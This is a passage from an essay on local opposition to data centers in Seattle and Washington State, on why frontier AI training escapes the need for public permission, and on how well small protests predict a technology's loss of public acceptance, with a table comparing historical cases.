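Some of the developers gave up before the city acted. Two companies dropped their plans during the letter-writing campaign, and others later withdrew. None had formally requested power by the start of May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026), so they had not yet invested much. Objectors have the most leverage at that stage, when a company can still go elsewhere cheaply. Two other large projects entered permitting just before the halt took effect, according to Krieg's *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (2026).

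A local halt can also push a project into a neighboring area. Campaigners in Spokane worry about a 1,000-megawatt data center planned for Airway Heights, just outside the area covered by the city's halt. Evan Sutton, who organized one of the Seattle events, said communities shouldn't have to play "whack-a-mole" with developers, which is why his group wants a statewide halt.

The state has been less willing. A bill to set basic rules for data centers failed in 2026 after intense lobbying by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. On 30 November, Governor Bob Ferguson promised the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country and an end to a tax break worth $25 million a year, but not the three-year halt that campaigners wanted (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). The rules under discussion would make developers cover the cost of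 their electricity so that other customers' bills don't rise, and would ban secrecy agreements with public agencies. Many opponents might accept a data center on those terms.

### Why a training run is harder to refuse

A social license is the informal acceptance of an activity by the people it affects. The idea is useful for data centers because, like mines, they have fixed locations. The people who live nearby will hear the fans and share the water supply. The company needs land, a permit and a grid connection, and someone accountable to those residents can usually refuse at least one of them. In Seattle, for example, the city owns the electric utility. In Walla Walla, a county official decides whether Amazon must study the full environmental impact of its project before building.

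By contrast, an American company in 2026 could start training a more powerful frontier model without asking anyone for permission or holding a hearing. The neighbors of a data center can't tell whether the computers inside are answering questions about recipes or training the next model. If one city objects, the company can use computers in another state or country, and the finished model will still reach that city.

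Refusing data centers is an indirect way to slow frontier AI, because the largest models need enormous amounts of electricity. If enough places refused, new models would probably arrive later and cost more. But the method is clumsy, because it would also hold back unrelated computing and wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous system in existing buildings.

Some people already seem to be opposing data centers as a way to object to AI as a whole. Speakers at the Seattle hearing complained about job losses and inequality as well as water and power. Council member Debora Juarez, who could vote only on data centers, said that if she could, she "would do a complete stop of AI and data centers". Opposition to data centers therefore probably includes some opposition to frontier AI, but a permit vote doesn't show how much.

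Legislators could give the public a direct way to refuse frontier training by requiring a license for the largest runs, as governments do for reactors. Objectors could then challenge a license in court, as the towns around Wyhl did, and their refusal would have consequences. Licensing would also make it much easier to find out whether the public accepted frontier training, because the process would require someone to ask them.

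### Hits, false alarms and forgotten protests

| Case | Early protest | Opinion at the time | Objectors' leverage | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, Britain | About 30 people at Lyng, 1999 | 58% opposed GM food in 1998 | Supermarkets could drop products | No commercial farming | Hit, though opposition had fallen to 36% by late 2003 |
| Wyhl reactor | About 300 people, 1975 | 55% of village voters agreed to sell the land; strong opposition nearby | Courts, and a site they could occupy | Never built | Hit for the region |
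| Fessenheim reactors, France | Over 1,000 people, 1971 | Unclear | Very little | Ran from 1977 to 2020 | False alarm |
| Large Hadron Collider | A few people with lawsuits, 2008 | Unclear | None | Started as planned | False alarm |
| 5G masts | Thousands in Bern, 2019; arson in Britain, 2020 | Unclear for 5G; 52% of Britons worried about handsets in 2003 | Local permits, limited by national rules | Over two billion subscriptions | False alarm |
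| Data centers, Seattle | 52 speakers and up to 98,000 letter writers, 2026 | 61% of Americans opposed one nearby | Permits and a city-owned utility | One-year halt | Hit so far |
| Data centers, Washington State | Hundreds of people at 19 events, 2026 | As above | State legislators | Governor wants rules without a halt | Undecided |

The objectors' leverage separates the hits from the false alarms much better than the size of the early protest does. In each hit, the objectors could go to someone with the power and a reason to say no, such as a supermarket, a judge or a city council. Thirty people in a maize field were on the winning side while thousands in Bern were not, so size doesn't separate the cases. Leverage doesn't show what most people thought, though, and three of the seven cases have no good poll.

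The table's three hits and three false alarms don't show that half of all small protests foretell a real loss of acceptance, because people remember a small protest mostly for what came after it. Historians write about the 300 farmers at Wyhl because 20,000 people followed them. In October 1997, hundreds of people protested at Cape Canaveral against the launch of Cassini, a space probe that carried plutonium. The launch went ahead, and few people now remember the protest.

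A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that 100 new technologies each provoke a small protest and that 10 of them later lose public acceptance. Writers record all 10 of those protests but only 10 of the other 90. A reader who relied on their accounts would find that 10 of the 20 protests, or 50 percent, preceded a loss of acceptance, when the true share was 10 percent.

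Systematic records have gaps too. O'Brien compiled a catalogue of British protests against GM from newspaper archives for 1996 to 2016, and he warns that it omits some events because editors chose not to cover them. If newspapers missed protests in one of Britain's most famous environmental campaigns, they probably missed many more against technologies that drew less interest.

Even an accurate hit rate would leave out the technologies that lost acceptance without any early protest. If nearly every major technology attracts a few dozen determined opponents, a small protest is about as likely against a technology that keeps public acceptance as against one that loses it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Studies that estimate this ratio from an unbiased sample are hard to find. A researcher could do so by listing important technologies from a source such as old patent records, before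 checking whether anyone had protested them, and then searching local newspapers for opposition to each one.
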